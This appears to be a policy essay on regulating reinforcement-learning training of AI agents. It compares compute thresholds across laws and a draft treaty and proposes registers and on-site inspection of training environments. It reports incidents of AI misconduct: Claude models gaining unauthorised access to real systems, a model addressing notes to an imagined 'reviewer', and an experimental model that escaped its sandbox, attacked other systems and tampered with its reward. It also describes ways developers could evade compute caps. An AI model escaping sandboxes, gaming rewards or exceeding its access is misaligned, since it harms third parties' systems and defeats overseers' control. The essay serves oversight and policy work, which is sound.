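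For this threshold, the guidelines count the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds on. They also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. This presumably covers RL rollouts, though the guidelines don't mention them. The compute used to generate publicly accessible data doesn't count, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The compute used to train the parent model in distillation doesn't count either. The imitator in the example would therefore stay below the EU's threshold.

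The guidelines also exclude research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. Under that rule, most of the repeated uses in Mechanize's estimate would probably not count toward the RL developer's total, so the total would return to the $480 figure.

Providers' compute estimates may be off by up to 30%. For the base model, that error is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 17,000 times the compute used to generate the trajectories and train on them, so a regulator who relied on these totals would not notice the imitation.

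California's SB 53 (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes the developer makes. The law doesn't mention the compute used to generate data or train a teacher model.

New York's RAISE Act comes closer to addressing imitation. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The original model's compute thus helped determine whether the distilled model was covered, but wasn't added to its total. The $320 imitation would not have been covered unless the cost of its base model also counted. Lawmakers have since amended the act to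 bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI applies its limits to each run that adjusts a model's weights. Its definition of FLOP doesn't mention generated data or teacher models, but the draft lists data generation and data curation among the methods for creating frontier models. Its restrictions on research might therefore cover new ways of producing environments.

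| | Base model's compute | Compute to generate data | Teacher's training | Separate limit on post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Counts | Counts if the data is private | Doesn't count | No |
| California's SB 53 | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Not spelled out | Not mentioned | Can bring the student under the law | No |
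| MIRI draft | Doesn't count for older models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 10²³ FLOP |

Of the proposals discussed so far, only Aguirre's accounting adds the teacher's training compute to the imitator's. But his cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, so the imitator's 2.9 × 10²⁵ would still be legal.

### A separate limit on post-training

MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is meant mainly for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that were trained with more than the treaty's general cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these have public weights, so nobody can stop people from using them, but a treaty could still prevent large modifications. The 32-billion-weight base model would be one of these models, and both developers would be modifying it.

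A limit of this kind suits agent training much better than a general cap does, because it excludes the compute someone else used to train the base model and can be set low enough to affect RL. At Mechanize's prices, the RL developer would exceed the 10²³ FLOP limit many times over in a single run. By the direct count, the run would use 8 × 10²² FLOP, which might just be legal but is still above the 10²² FLOP at which inspectors have to approve it. For this model, a run would reach that approval threshold at about 1,200 tasks with attempts of 500,000 tokens, or 6,100 tasks with attempts of 100,000 tokens.

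The draft would also make it hard to carry out that much RL in secret, because it requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. On the largest cluster allowed outside such facilities, the RL developer's run would take five to twenty months, while the imitator's would take at most ten hours.

Developers could try to split one large run into many small ones, each below 10²² FLOP. The draft's definitions set limits for each run separately, so it would be safer to add up all the post-training that a model and its earlier versions have received since the treaty took effect. An inspector could then compare the declared total with how long the developer's chips had been running.

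Better tasks would also let developers achieve more within the same limit. Scher and colleagues say that an innovation that used fine-tuning compute much more efficiently would be a major risk to the agreement and might come with little warning. Their draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the compute limits immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would be a security risk. That could help after a sudden advance, but only if someone detected the advance.

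Lowering the compute cap far enough to catch the imitator isn't realistic. A single chip can do the imitator's training in two to seven days, and a cap that low would prohibit much of the fine-tuning that universities and ordinary companies do.

### Reviewing environments where the chips are

An inspector can use a compute limit to identify large training runs, but not to find out what a model learns in them. For runs above the limit, a regulator could also review the environments. The regulator would not have to find every environment in the world, because the rule would cover only those that a developer wanted to use at a monitored site.

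Such a review could start with a register, completed by the developer before a large RL run, that lists each environment, its tasks, its verifier and where it runs, with a digital fingerprint of every file. The register would have to include environments that a vendor hosts elsewhere, since an inspector in the data centre wouldn't find their files there. The training system could then refuse rewards from any unregistered environment.

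Inspectors would next test a sample of the training environments. They could use two checks that Anthropic now requires of outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that before these testers begin, they should have the model try to escape from the sandbox, the closed-off computer system in which the test runs. They should also confirm that every task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible one often look for a way around it. Inspectors could also submit deliberately bad solutions to see whether the verifier rewarded them.

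Random sampling works well for finding common faults but badly for finding rare ones. If one task in ten has a faulty verifier, a random sample of 30 tasks has about a 96% chance of including at least one faulty task. But if a developer hid ten forbidden tasks among 10,000, an inspector would need to check about 2,600 tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At an hour per task, that is more than a year of work for one person, so inspectors would need software to search the rest.

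Finally, inspectors would approve or refuse the run. The MIRI draft already includes most of the procedures for this. Inspectors approve runs in writing at the site, where they can read the training data but can't take it away. They can also demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.

The draft doesn't name environments or verifiers, so it would need to state that both count as training data. It would also need to cover tasks that software generates during the run. The draft lets inspectors approve a set of small modifications in advance. They could similarly approve a task generator and its verifier, then check a sample of the generated tasks.

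Inspectors could apply these controls without predicting exactly what a model will learn, but they would still need a rule for refusing environments. A faulty verifier or an insecure sandbox is fairly easy to define. It is harder to decide whether an ordinary office task teaches too much autonomy, and being on site doesn't help with that.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped

Two leading laboratories sorted their own training by risk and stopped some of it in 2026. After disclosing in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three tests, Anthropic paused what it called higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, but only for unreleased models. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

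By the end of August, most of the RL had resumed, but some environments were still paused, pending either human review or better monitoring software. Anthropic could therefore pause and resume environments individually, which a regulator would need it to do.

An earlier, broader pause came in April 2026, when Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It rewrote the underlying software, set a common specification and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as faulty tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

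Anthropic can also undo training. In February it discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model after the model began addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. It went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments before continuing. An inspector who found a forbidden environment partway through a run could order the developer to do the same.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that such reviews matter for safety. The company trained a model on 80 of its real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment doesn't show what 80 bad environments would do among thousands of good ones, and another language model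 simulated all the systems that the trained model attacked.

OpenAI sorted its work more coarsely, by model and subject. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause followed the hack of Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI wrote that it now requires its strictest security for any work that involves its Astra models or hacking. Many of those jobs remained paused until the company could move them to more secure systems, and it prioritized safety research. OpenAI's account doesn't show that it reviewed individual environments.

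In September OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but they are harder to apply to training because the model doesn't exist yet. A safety case for an RL run would have to rest on what an inspector can examine beforehand, such as the verifiers, sandbox, monitoring and stopping conditions.

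The pauses are stronger evidence than the proposal, because the companies lost weeks of work to them. They show that large developers can identify risky environments, stop using them and restart later. But both companies were looking for environments that were insecure, involved hacking or rewarded cheating. Neither was trying to limit how autonomous its models became, and an environment for week-long office projects with none of these problems could have passed Anthropic's review.

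The review was unreliable even for faults that Anthropic was looking for. Staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It added that reducing cheating in RL becomes harder as models advance. A government inspector with less time and less knowledge of the systems would probably miss more.

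### What outsiders could confirm

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. Anthropic hasn't published how many environments it uses, so outsiders can't tell how many the "over 10%" represents. They also can't tell what made an environment "higher-risk". Anthropic plans to work with METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, on an independent review of the incidents, but that review wouldn't necessarily confirm which environments the company had stopped using.

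Monitoring the chips wouldn't confirm a pause in one environment either, because the laboratory can use the same chips to train in another, and its electricity use might not change. Only a complete halt to training would be visible from outside.

Inspectors with access to a monitored site could compare the environment files with the register, look for rollouts dated after a pause began, and replay part of the run to check that the records were genuine. The register would make replay easier because inspectors would know in advance which tasks and verifiers to expect.

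This would let inspectors check that a declared run used approved environments. They couldn't rule out a second run on undeclared chips, so the review depends on the chip register that the cap also needs. They would also have to trust the developer's account of where imported trajectories came from, unless the company that produced them helped verify it.

### Who would escape, and who would pay

Small developers would largely escape a review at monitored sites. The imitator in the example needs no approval under the MIRI draft, because its training uses less than a hundredth of the compute at which approval is required. It can also train on a cluster small enough that it is not required to be in a declared facility.

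Controls on large sites would still affect small developers indirectly. Imitation works best with a strong teacher model, so if no laboratory could train a more autonomous model, imitators would have nothing better to copy. This is a good reason to review large RL runs even if small ones go unreviewed. Such reviews would not stop small developers from imitating the capable agents that companies already sell or release openly. Small developers can also follow imitation with RL runs that need only a few servers.

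A cap that counts all the compute ever used to train a model is hard to apply to open base models. If the cap were 10²⁵ FLOP and a company published a model trained with exactly that much, anyone who fine-tuned it would break the cap with their first step. If the law ignored the base model's compute, a developer could have one company train the base model and another do the post-training, each with its own allowance. A separate limit on post-training would let people fine-tune open models within that limit. To keep developers from dividing the work among companies, the law would also have to track the model from one owner to the next and add up the post-training each has done.

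That is easy when a developer openly builds on a known model, and much harder when it learns from another model's outputs. A laboratory could buy trajectories from a reseller who didn't know which model had generated them, or combine trajectories from five teacher models. Those teachers may themselves have learned from older models, so a law that counted teachers would have to decide how far back to go. The dispute over whether Moonshot distilled Claude shows how long such questions can remain open, even when a government makes the accusation. A cap is poorly suited to settling them, because a finding about one teacher could make a legal model illegal after its release.

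It would be more practical to require large developers to name their teacher models and report how many trajectories they used. Regulators could then choose which models to test without having to assign each trajectory a share of the teacher model's training compute.

The burden on harmless work depends mostly on which compute the law counts and where it sets the thresholds. If a hospital trained an open model on 1,000 transcripts from a commercial model to fill in insurance forms, and the law counted the commercial model's training, the hospital could exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP after spending a few dollars on its own compute. Under MIRI's draft, which sets the threshold for approval at 10²² FLOP, the hospital wouldn't have to tell anyone. The draft also allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, some of which could exceed the general cap under supervision.

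Companies above the line would face delays. Anthropic's freeze lasted a month, even though the company knew its own environments and wanted to fix them. An outside authority would take longer at first, and a developer might want to change its tasks every week. Approving a developer's generators, verifiers and sandbox once, then sampling new tasks as they arrived, would take much less time than approving each task. It would also let more bad tasks through. That may be acceptable for faulty spreadsheet exercises but not for environments that reward hacking, which are few enough for inspectors to read individually before a run begins.
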